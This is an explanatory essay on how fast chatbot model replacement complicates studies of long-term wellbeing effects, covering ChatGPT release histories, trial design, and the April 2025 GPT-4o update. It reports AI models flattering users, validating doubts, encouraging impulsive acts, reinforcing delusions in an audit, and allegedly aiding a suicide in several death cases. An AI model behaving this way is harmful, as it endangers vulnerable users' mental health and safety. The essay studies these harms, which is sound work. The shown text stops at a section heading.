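# Wellbeing effects that take months and chatbot models that are replaced within weeks

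## The two time scales and the question of what caused an outcome

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat products built on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says more than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. Some of them use it for advice or company, and researchers want to know whether long-term use makes them lonelier or more dependent on the product, and whether it improves or harms their mental health.

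Effects on wellbeing may take months to appear, while developers change the models every few weeks. By the time anyone measures the outcome, the user has often used several models under one product name, and the developer may have withdrawn the first one. This makes it hard to determine how much of the outcome a given model, behaviour or pattern of use caused.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and removed it from ChatGPT as planned 174 days later, on 14 October. The removal notice appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that reproduces the company's announcements. A study that checked on people 26 weeks (182 days) after they first used GPT-5.5 would have reached its earliest participants on 22 October, eight days after the model left ChatGPT. Those participants would all have been paying customers, because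 the April model was available only to them, as NDTV's *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT A Smarter, Sharper Default Model, Free for Everyone* explained. Everyone else could first use a GPT-5.5 model on 5 May, through a variant called GPT-5.5 Instant, so their earliest 26-week follow-up would have fallen on 3 November.

GPT-5.5 stayed in the API, which lets developers send requests to a model from their own software, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* had reported it would. A researcher could therefore still put questions to GPT-5.5 in November. But the API does not include ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation), its memory of the user, or its menus and limits. In the sense that matters for wellbeing, a model version is the model as served to users at a given time, including its system prompt and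 settings, and that version is no longer available once the product changes.

OpenAI has withdrawn other models in the same order, first from ChatGPT and later from the API, so anyone who wants to test an old model has to do it before API access ends. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* covers the withdrawals of 13 February and 11 March 2026, which left API access in place. GPT-5, released in August 2025, left ChatGPT in February. A developer in the forum thread *Clarification needed* quoted a notice that its dated snapshots, models offered under a fixed identifier, would leave the API on 10 December 2026. That gives GPT-5 about six months in ChatGPT and sixteen in the API. API access can end sooner for other models. Another forum post, *Deprecation notice*, gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", nineteen weeks after GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT. For models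 marked as previews, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page allows for as little as two weeks' notice.

### How often the model changes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* log changes to ChatGPT by date, and with a few press reports they allow a fairly full reconstruction of what free users encountered. The reconstruction below starts on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free accounts, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) covered the change of 5 May, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) covered the change of 6 August.

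| Date | What changed for free users | Kind of change | Days since the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes the default | new model | – |
| 22 Jan 2026 | more conversational default personality | system prompt | 42 |
| 10 Feb | more measured, grounded tone | update, same name | 19 |
| 3 Mar | GPT-5.3 Instant | new model | 21 |
| 16 Mar | less teaser-style phrasing | update, same name | 13 |
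| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | new model | 50 |
| 28 May | more natural everyday conversation | update, same name | 23 |
| 6 Aug | GPT-5.6 Luna | new model | 70 |
| October | GPT-6 Luna | new model | – |
| 29 Oct | shorter, less flattering answers | update, same name | – |

Between 11 December and 6 August, the name of the default model changed three times, on average once every 79 days. There were seven logged changes in total, an average of one every 34 days. The longest stretch without a logged change was ten weeks, so nobody on the free plan could have used a single version for 26 weeks during that period.

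The three kinds of change differ in how easily an outsider notices them. A new model comes with a new name and usually some press. A silent update changes the behaviour of the served model but keeps its name, even if the developer mentions the change in a log. A new system prompt changes only the trained model's instructions, but one introduced on 22 January changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. For most of 2025, the name would have been an even poorer guide to how the model behaved. OpenAI logged five changes to GPT-4o between January and May of that year, one of which reversed another, before GPT-5 took over as the default in August.

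A model's settings can also change, sometimes by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the reasoning time at two levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The change unintentionally reduced the time at a third level too, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. A study that recorded only the model's name would have missed these changes.

All this describes one plan of one product. Axios reported that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after the change of 5 May, so it would have been available to them for about 22 weeks in total. Claude and Gemini models are replaced on their own schedules. Rankings of the most capable models are also not much help in working out when users' models change. One could measure how long each model stays at the top of, say, the capability index that the research group Epoch AI maintains, but a new leader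 from one company does not change the models that another company's customers use. The new leader may also be available only to subscribers, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it reached ChatGPT in July. And an unannounced update can make a model warmer or colder without changing its capability ranking.

Two people on the same plan may get different models on the same day. In the autumn of 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose which model answered, and OpenAI had it send the parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress better and began sending such conversations there instead. Storyboard18 reported that automatic switching ended for free users in December. While it lasted, the choice of model depended partly on the user's state of mind, so comparing people who got the reasoning model with people who did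 not would partly have meant comparing distressed people with calmer ones. Heavy use also affects which model replies, because subscribers who reach their message limits are switched to a fallback model. The update of 29 October 2026 reached Plus and Pro subscribers only in that fallback.

### Counting versions inside an outcome window

The outcome window, *D*, is the time between a person's first exposure to a model and the measurement of the wellbeing outcome. The release interval, *R*, is the time between the release of one model version and its replacement for the same users. If replacements come at regular intervals and people start using the product at random times, the average number of replacements during the outcome window is *D*/*R*.

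| | *D* = 4 weeks | *D* = 26 weeks | *D* = 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 6 weeks | 0.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| *R* = 12 weeks | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

When *R* is 12 weeks and *D* is 4, the average of a third of a replacement per user means that one user in three sees a replacement and the others see none. If *D* is 26 weeks instead, every user sees at least two. A user always encounters one more version than the number of replacements. A user who starts at a random moment has on average only half an interval left on the first version, which is three weeks out of 26 when the interval is six weeks.

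The free plan fits either row, depending on which changes are counted. For someone who began on 5 May 2026 and filled in a questionnaire on 3 November, the model's name changed twice (to GPT-5.6 Luna and to GPT-6 Luna), close to the 2.2 in the lower row. Including the updates of 28 May and 29 October gives five versions and four changes, close to the 4.3 in the upper row. For wellbeing, the upper row is safer to plan with, because several of the updates that kept the old name were about tone.

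### Exposure history and carryover

The exposure history of such a user is the sequence of versions they used before answering the questionnaire, with the dates and amount of use of each. Leaving dates and amounts aside for now, we can write it as *h* = (*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₖ). The outcome at the end of the window, *Y*(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₖ), then depends on the whole sequence, along with everything else in the person's life.

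Waiting 26 weeks makes sense only if effects build up or linger. If they do, a score taken on 3 November can also reflect versions earlier than the one of 29 October. An effect of an earlier version that persists while the user is on a later one is called carryover. The same problem occurs in crossover trials, in which each patient takes several drugs in turn. The usual remedy there is a pause between drugs long enough for the first to wear off, but ChatGPT's users have no such pause between versions.

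Some carryover comes through the person, who may have started talking to the assistant every night or stopped calling a friend. Some also comes through the product, because a new model may continue a conversation that another model began, and its replies depend partly on the earlier text. OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models when it retired GPT-5.1, and it did the same with GPT-5.2 on 12 June 2026, as Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) recorded. OpenAI warns users that replies may differ when they continue such a chat.

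How much the early versions matter at the end depends on how fast their effects fade. Suppose a user starts on a release day, *R* is six weeks and the measurement comes at week 26, so that the user has four versions for six weeks each and a fifth for two. Suppose also that every week of use adds the same effect, which halves every eight weeks. At week 26, the six weeks on version 1 then count for as much as 0.8 weeks of fresh use, and the two weeks on version 5 count for 1.8. If the effect takes a year to halve, the figures are 4.4 and 2.0, so version 1 counts for more than twice as much as version 5. Without some knowledge of how fast the effects fade, a researcher can't tell whether a score mostly reflects the newest version or one that OpenAI withdrew months ago.

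That calculation made the generous assumption that the effects add up, and they may not. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and nineteen days later it made the tone more measured. Someone who had grown used to the January version may have felt the second change as a loss, while someone who opened an account on 11 February would not have noticed a change. The same February version could therefore affect these two people by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

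"The effect of version 3" needs a comparison, such as *Y*(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄) minus *Y*(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃′, *v*₄), where *v*₃′ is whatever the user would have had instead. That might be another six weeks of version 2, an early release of version 4, or no assistant at all, and each gives a different result. The earlier and later versions must also be specified, because *v*₁ and *v*₂ shaped the user before version 3 was released, and *v*₄ may have undone or reinforced what version 3 did. An early version can even drive the user away before they ever use version 3.

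Even when the question of what caused an outcome has an answer, that answer can be hard to find. When a company moves everybody on a plan to a new model on one date, the version changes at the same time as whatever else happened that month, such as exams or a bad news cycle. A developer can address this by keeping a random share of users, called a holdback group, on the old version for a while. Researchers outside the company cannot do this, so they have to compare users who started at different times and therefore used different sequences of versions. Those users may also differ in other ways, since people who signed up in the first week of a release are unlikely to resemble people who signed up six months later.

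### Four things one might blame or credit

Much of the difficulty comes from asking about a model version when the decision is about something else. An outcome that appears months later could be attributed to at least four things.

A single version is the right thing to study if the decision is whether to roll a model back, keep it on sale or hold somebody liable for what it did to a particular user. But rollbacks happen much faster than wellbeing effects appear. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A six-month questionnaire would come too late for a decision like that, though its results could still matter to a court, or to developers who go on using the model through the API.

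A behavioural property is a measurable trait, such as warmth or flattery, that different versions show to different degrees. These traits outlast versions. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable, and eighteen months and several model generations later, it was again reducing overly flattering language, in GPT-6. If a study could show what flattery does to people over half a year, the result would help developers decide how to train the next model and word its system prompt, and would give regulators a specific behaviour to write a rule about. This assumes that flattery from GPT-4o and flattery from GPT-6 affect people in the same way, which has to be tested because using the same word for both doesn't show that their effects are the same.

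A study of AI use as a whole compares using an assistant, in whatever version its developer is serving, with using it less or not at all. Parents, schools, doctors and users face this choice, and the constant replacement of models is part of what they are choosing. Carryover between versions is no longer a problem, because the exposure is the whole sequence of versions. However, the result is an average over the versions served in the months studied. If the process keeps changing over time (nonstationarity), a sound estimate from 2025 may describe 2027 badly.

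Last, there is how the developer trains and releases models: what feedback it trains on, what it tests before a launch, how fast it replaces a model and how much warning it gives. These practices change more slowly than the models do. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The default model changed several times in the following year. A board, an auditor or a legislator would want to know whether commitments of this kind, and the testing behind them, lead to better outcomes. But there are only a few large developers, each with one history, so the evidence will be limited for a long time. The Spec also describes intended behaviour, which differs from what users actually get.

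### Why a longer trial makes another problem worse

The obvious way to study slow effects is to run a longer experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes two limits on what a trial can show. It covers trials that randomly assign people to have or not have access to AI and then compare how they do. It warns that even a sound trial does not by itself show that the effect holds for other versions of the system or that it will persist beyond the study period. A study can have either limit without the other.

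The main weakness of a four-week trial is that it may not show whether effects last. Long, Wang and colleagues make the general case against short studies in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025), a workshop proposal by researchers who build interactive tools. They argue that early excitement distorts first impressions, and that people need time to learn a tool and then find uses for it that its makers did not plan. Their argument is about tools in general and includes no data on loneliness or dependence, but it applies reasonably well to both. According to the guidelines, harmful psychological effects may also emerge only after sustained use, or once the tool is taken away.

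The guidelines recommend pinning the model version (holding it fixed for the whole study), because an update halfway through makes it unclear what the participants received. With *R* at 12 weeks, a pinned trial that is lengthened to a year and begins on release day ends four versions later, and the analysis and writing-up take further time. Its result would be a good estimate for a model that the public no longer uses. Participants in both the treatment and comparison groups also have the current product available on their phones throughout the year, and a longer trial gives them more opportunities to use it.

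Letting the version change during the trial avoids that artificial situation, but the trial then measures the effect of AI use as a whole. The treatment is access to a product during particular months, and the result applies to the sequence of versions in use during that time. A pinned trial can show the effect of one version, and perhaps of a particular behaviour if the researchers vary it on purpose. In both designs, the extra months needed to test whether effects persist widen the gap between the versions studied and the versions in use. The guidelines allow a trial to define its treatment as either access in general or access to a pinned version, but researchers have to choose before the trial starts.

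One trial could in principle compare several chatbot versions and establish how far results from one apply to the others, but it would need a large sample. The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of evidence than usual (a *p*-value below 0.005) and suggest planning for modest effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.3, the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect requires about 300 people in each group. By the guidelines' rule of thumb, testing whether an effect differs between conditions takes roughly four times the sample, or about 1,200 people per group, all of whom have to stay in the trial for the full window.

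The guidelines deal mostly with human performance, such as coding or diagnosis, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They recommend version records and monitoring for drift to address the mismatch of time scales, but by their own account the basic difficulty remains. They also provide a template for stating a claim with its limits: in this population, assignment to this kind of access caused this change in this outcome, compared with this alternative, over this period. For a single unchanged version on ChatGPT's free plan between December 2025 and August 2026, that period could have been at most ten weeks.

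## GPT-4o from release to retirement, beside the evidence on its users

GPT-4o was the ChatGPT model most likely to have stayed in use long enough for researchers to study slow effects on its users. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 641 days later, after 451 days as the default. Wu (2026) calculated these figures from OpenAI's records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. No model since the original ChatGPT had been the default for so long. But the name covered a series of versions. OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, about one every ten weeks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

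The table sets the model's history beside the dates on which evidence about its users appeared.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o | Evidence about its users |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | release | – |
| 25 Mar 2025 | – | paper on a four-week trial |
| Apr 2025 | – | analysis of 3 million conversations |
| 24–28 Apr 2025 | OpenAI releases a flattering update and begins to withdraw it | user feedback within days |
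| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it; it later returns for paying users | first wave of protest posts |
| Sept 2025 | some emotional conversations go to other models | – |
| 29 Jan 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement | protest posts increase |
| 13 Feb 2026 | retirement from ChatGPT | protest posts reach their peak |
| 17 Feb 2026 | the ChatGPT version leaves the API | – |
| Aug 2026 | – | study of the protest posts |

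The trial is the only entry on the right that measured changes in wellbeing. It tracked them over four weeks, whereas GPT-4o was the default model for 64 weeks.

### A trial of voices and topics

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the trial as a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Some people typed to the ordinary ChatGPT. Others spoke to it, with a system prompt instructing it either to be formal and composed or to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. They talked about anything they liked,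 a personal topic set each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with sleep, work or other activities).

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that neither the way of communicating nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. They reported this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which appears to be a later account of the same trial. The March 2025 text had reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjustment for the minutes each person spent.

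That adjustment for minutes of use is a reason to prefer the later result. Typing participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day and those with the expressive voice 6.2, so the assigned condition itself changed how long people used the chatbot. Matching people on minutes therefore compares unusually keen typists with ordinary users of the voice, which partly undoes the similarity between groups that random assignment had created.

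People in every group who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to finish the month lonelier, less sociable, more dependent on it and with more problematic use. The differences were small. In the March text, one standard deviation more daily use was associated with loneliness 0.03 points higher on a 1-to-4 scale and dependence 0.10 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, heavier use may not have caused these differences. The analysis adjusted for initial loneliness, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

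The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what AI use as a whole does to people. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month across the groups, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could account for both. The trial was better suited to testing the effect of a behavioural property, because the two voice conditions differed only in a system prompt. If dropout was even, about 330 people finished in each of the text and voice conditions, enough to make it unlikely that an expressive manner has a large effect over four weeks.

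The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but kept only 39 per cent of them. They excluded anyone who missed three daily sessions in a row, wrote too few messages or strayed from the assigned way of communicating. People who disliked their version or found it upsetting may be missing from the results. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of use, so the baseline includes any jump in the first few days.

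A strong effect on a few people may not show in an average over 981. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, using an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the conversations' emotional signals. A trial that asks ordinary volunteers for five minutes a day will include few such people. The heaviest user in the 981-person trial averaged under 28 minutes a day.

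### Which GPT-4o the participants used

Fang and colleagues identify the model only as GPT-4o. In their methods section, they give no dated snapshot and no start or end date for the trial, and they do not mention keeping the version fixed. OpenAI may have kept it fixed, since it was a partner in the trial and participants used accounts set up for the trial. If it did not, and major updates came at regular ten-week intervals, a four-week period had about a 40 per cent chance of containing one. Such an update might have reached all the groups at the same time. The comparison between them would then still be fair, but it would cover two versions of GPT-4o.

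Outside researchers also cannot settle the matter by testing the model now, because the GPT-4o that remains in the API is older than the one most people were using through 2025. Wu found that its last dated snapshot there is from November 2024. OpenAI offered the later ChatGPT version in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that pointed to the new version after each update. In March 2025 it said that it planned to bring those improvements to a dated model, but by August 2026 it had not done so. It removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

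Before the trial, nearly half the participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and about a third used other assistants more than a few times a week. Those who had used companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance, ended with higher dependence. The researchers suggest that these participants may have brought habits from those products, but they may also have been more prone to dependence in the first place.

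### The update of April 2025

A month after the trial's paper appeared, OpenAI began releasing another new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. During training, a developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this version, OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

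The new version did well on most of the company's checks. It generally scored well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process.

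OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It has since said this was the wrong decision.

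By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, a user could have used the old version, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again.

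OpenAI could act this fast because the fault was visible in the replies. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and a reader could recognise this without knowing what became of the user. Measuring the effects on users would have taken far too long. A study like the MIT one, begun on 25 April, would have given its last questionnaires on 23 May, and OpenAI would have had to keep the flattering version running until then in a product with 500 million weekly users. Because OpenAI withdrew that version, people answering a questionnaire in late May would have used it for about four days and another version for more than three weeks. Nobody can now separate the effect of those four days on people's loneliness or dependence from the effect of the weeks that followed.

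The rollback is therefore not evidence that the update harmed wellbeing. OpenAI reasonably judged that the behaviour was bad and might be risky. But in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, Jessica doubts that people's sense of what is appropriate in a model stays stable or reliably indicates how risky an update is. She expects it to shift as people learn what the models can do. If she is right, staff in 2025 and staff in 2027 might have the same impressions of a model but disagree about whether to release it, and only measured outcomes could show who was right.

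OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction is harder when models change so often. Long-term satisfaction also differs from wellbeing, since a person who depends on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it for months.

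### When the replacement itself affects people

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying users. That autumn OpenAI rerouted emotional conversations away from GPT-4o even when users had selected it, so people who had chosen it for companionship may have lost it when they valued it most. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire the model in about two weeks.

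Some of the protesters organised under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag on X from between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting surged in August, when GPT-4o first disappeared, and peaked around the model's retirement in February. Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into categories Wu had defined.

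About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping the model. The most common reason, given in 37 per cent of them, was trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, followed by the model's style of conversation (31 per cent) and the belief that it had no equivalent (28 per cent). Only 2 per cent of all posts clear enough to classify were mainly about moving to an alternative. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available.

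These figures describe committed protesters, who wrote almost ten posts each on average. They can't show how many GPT-4o users felt a loss, and the study didn't measure wellbeing. A person who writes in public that a model was a friend may be making an argument as well as reporting a feeling. To check the reliability of the coding, one person has so far recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. Agreement with the majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the main categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coding of themes and demands has not yet been checked in this way.

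Despite those limits, the posts show that some people experienced a change of model as an event in their lives. Wu connects this with earlier work by Banks (2024) on the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion chatbot, which some users understood as a death. This matters for attribution because replacing a model can itself affect users, separately from the effects of the old and new models.

Suppose researchers had recruited regular GPT-4o users in May 2025 and measured their loneliness 26 weeks later, in November. If it had risen, the cause might have been months of talking to GPT-4o, the sudden loss of it in August, or something about GPT-5, and the researchers could not tell which from the final score. Harm from using GPT-4o would be a reason to withdraw such a model sooner, while harm from losing it would be a reason to withdraw it more gradually.

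The heaviest users of GPT-4o probably also had the most to lose from its withdrawal. In a study that spans a model's withdrawal, heavy users could therefore have worse outcomes even if the use itself did no harm. A withdrawal may also change how people answer questionnaires. The dependence scale in the MIT trial covers whether people could bear to lose access to the chatbot, and someone who has just lost a favourite model is likely to answer differently from someone only imagining it.

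More frequent measurement, such as weekly questionnaires like the trial's, might have shown whether loneliness jumped at the retirement or had been rising for months, if it had continued through 13 February 2026. But two weeks' notice leaves little time to set up such a study, and any measurement taken after the announcement would include people's reactions to the news.

### The complaint that studies describe old models

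In February 2026, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* argued that much AI research is out of date when it is published. Its main example was an Oxford University study in which people often got wrong health advice from AI. *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had objected that the participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, when ChatGPT already used GPT-5.2. An AI therapy study led by a Brown University researcher had tested models as old as GPT-3. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

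The objection is fair if the reader wants to know whether to trust today's ChatGPT with a medical question, but it is weaker against a finding about people. According to Axios, the wrong advice in the Oxford study came mostly from the way users asked their questions, and users may well ask a newer model in the same way. Researchers would not have to repeat the whole study to test whether the newer model handles those questions better. GPT-4o was also not yet fully obsolete, because paying users could still choose it until 13 February. A late result about GPT-4o is still relevant to anyone who spent a year with it, because it concerns something that happened to them.

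Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in the same article that peer-reviewed studies remain necessary because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. The April update partly supports her argument, since OpenAI's internal checks failed to stop it. But users and OpenAI's own staff caught the problem within three days, which is faster than any journal could have. Independent research is more useful for outcomes that develop slowly, because launch reviews don't measure them and companies have little reason to publish bad results.

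Independent researchers, however, get less access. The MIT trial had accounts set up for it and complete records of the conversations because OpenAI took part, and four of its eleven authors worked there. A team without such a partner could have published freely, but would have had more trouble finding out which versions its participants used. If the developer published a dated record of the versions served to participants, outside studies would be easier to interpret even after the models had been retired.

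Axios also reported that companies seem eager to train their models on criticism. Some studies may therefore go out of date because a developer fixed the problem they described, but that isn't a reason to stop doing them.

### Deaths after long conversations

The most serious claims about ChatGPT's effects on its users concern individual deaths. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), an opinion article in a mental-health journal, recounts three cases from public reports.

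A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly ended up giving him instructions and offering to help with a suicide note. The same month, a 25-year-old man previously diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder died in a confrontation he had provoked with police. ChatGPT had claimed to be a woman OpenAI had killed, and had encouraged his anger. In August 2025, a 56-year-old former technology worker killed his mother and then himself after months of using the chatbot. He had posted conversations in which it appeared to support his belief that she had poisoned him and was spying on him.

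The deaths are facts, and in principle anyone with the transcripts can check what the chatbot wrote, but the claim that the conversations caused the deaths is an allegation. Axios mentioned several lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some will reach a crisis in any given month whether or not a chatbot makes it worse. These cases cannot show how often a chatbot does make a crisis worse, because they come to public attention only after a death, and nobody has counted the people who had similar conversations and were unharmed or found them helpful.

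Attributing these cases to one version is harder still. Morrin names the product in each case but not the model behind it. The deaths of April 2025 are hard to connect with the flattering update, because that version was in full use for only a few days at the end of the month, and a conversation that had lasted for months must have taken place mostly with earlier ones. The man who died in August had probably used versions from both before and after the rollback, and GPT-5 became the default during that month. The company's logs could show which version wrote each message, but not what the person would have done if a different version had answered.

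Morrin argues that harm of this kind builds up gradually, through lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and growing certainty about a false belief, while most safety tests score a single reply or the end of a short conversation. Newer tests follow a simulated conversation turn by turn, but typically for only five to twelve turns. OpenAI published a 40-turn test in October 2025. By comparison, the teenager sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health alone.

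Longer simulations would still show only the model's side, because people in very different states of mind can write similar messages. Morrin therefore proposes asking users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue, then following up on their sleep and behaviour. He also wants clinicians to report suspected cases, and patients to donate their transcripts so that researchers can link them to health records. If the transcripts included the date and model version of every reply, and researchers knew how many people had used each version, they could compare rates of harm between versions.

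## Repeated tests of models whose name stayed the same

Many studies record a model's name, such as "GPT-4o" or "ChatGPT", but not which version wrote each reply. To check how much readers can infer from the name, researchers can give the model the same test twice, either through two routes or on two dates.

### ChatGPT in the app and through the API

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did both in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how readily ChatGPT feeds a user's delusions. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. It was instructed to trust the chatbot, latch on to appealing ideas and let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to start it. In one of the 14 opening messages, the user had slept for two hours and believed that lifts were stopping at whatever floor the user thought of.

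Each opening message began four 20-turn conversations, one each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface and one each through the API, for a total of 56. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the conversations in the ChatGPT interface.

Two assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows average scores per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

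| | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| Flattery | 1.66 (0.25) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.26) |
| All positive behaviours | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
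| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference in negative behaviour between the two is small enough to be chance. Testing only through the API would have shown negative behaviour falling by 85 per cent from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but in ChatGPT, which most people use, it fell by 69 per cent.

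The API leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt and possibly some of its safety filters. In the autumn of 2025, ChatGPT also had a router that was moving some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to other models. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this router in the API, so the API may leave it out too. Some of the ChatGPT replies they graded as GPT-4o's may therefore have come from another model. Similarly, a participant in a wellbeing study who selects GPT-4o and reports having used it could have received some replies from another model.

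Kirgis and colleagues compared two sets of API test results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, using GPT-5 to grade both. The first set came from SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied their opening messages and simulated user, and dated from mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5's launch. The second came from their own tests in early October. In August, the model offered in the API as GPT-5 produced about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October the positive behaviour outweighed the negative. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test probably doesn't explain the shift in GPT-5's results.

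Kirgis and colleagues write that the version had stayed the same, but this is doubtful because the endpoint's name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", is an alias that OpenAI points at whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is currently using. If the second test came after 3 October, when OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress better, the retraining could explain the reversal. OpenAI logged that update, but a researcher who recorded only the model's name would have written the same name in August and October.

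### The same prompts to GPT-4.1, a year apart

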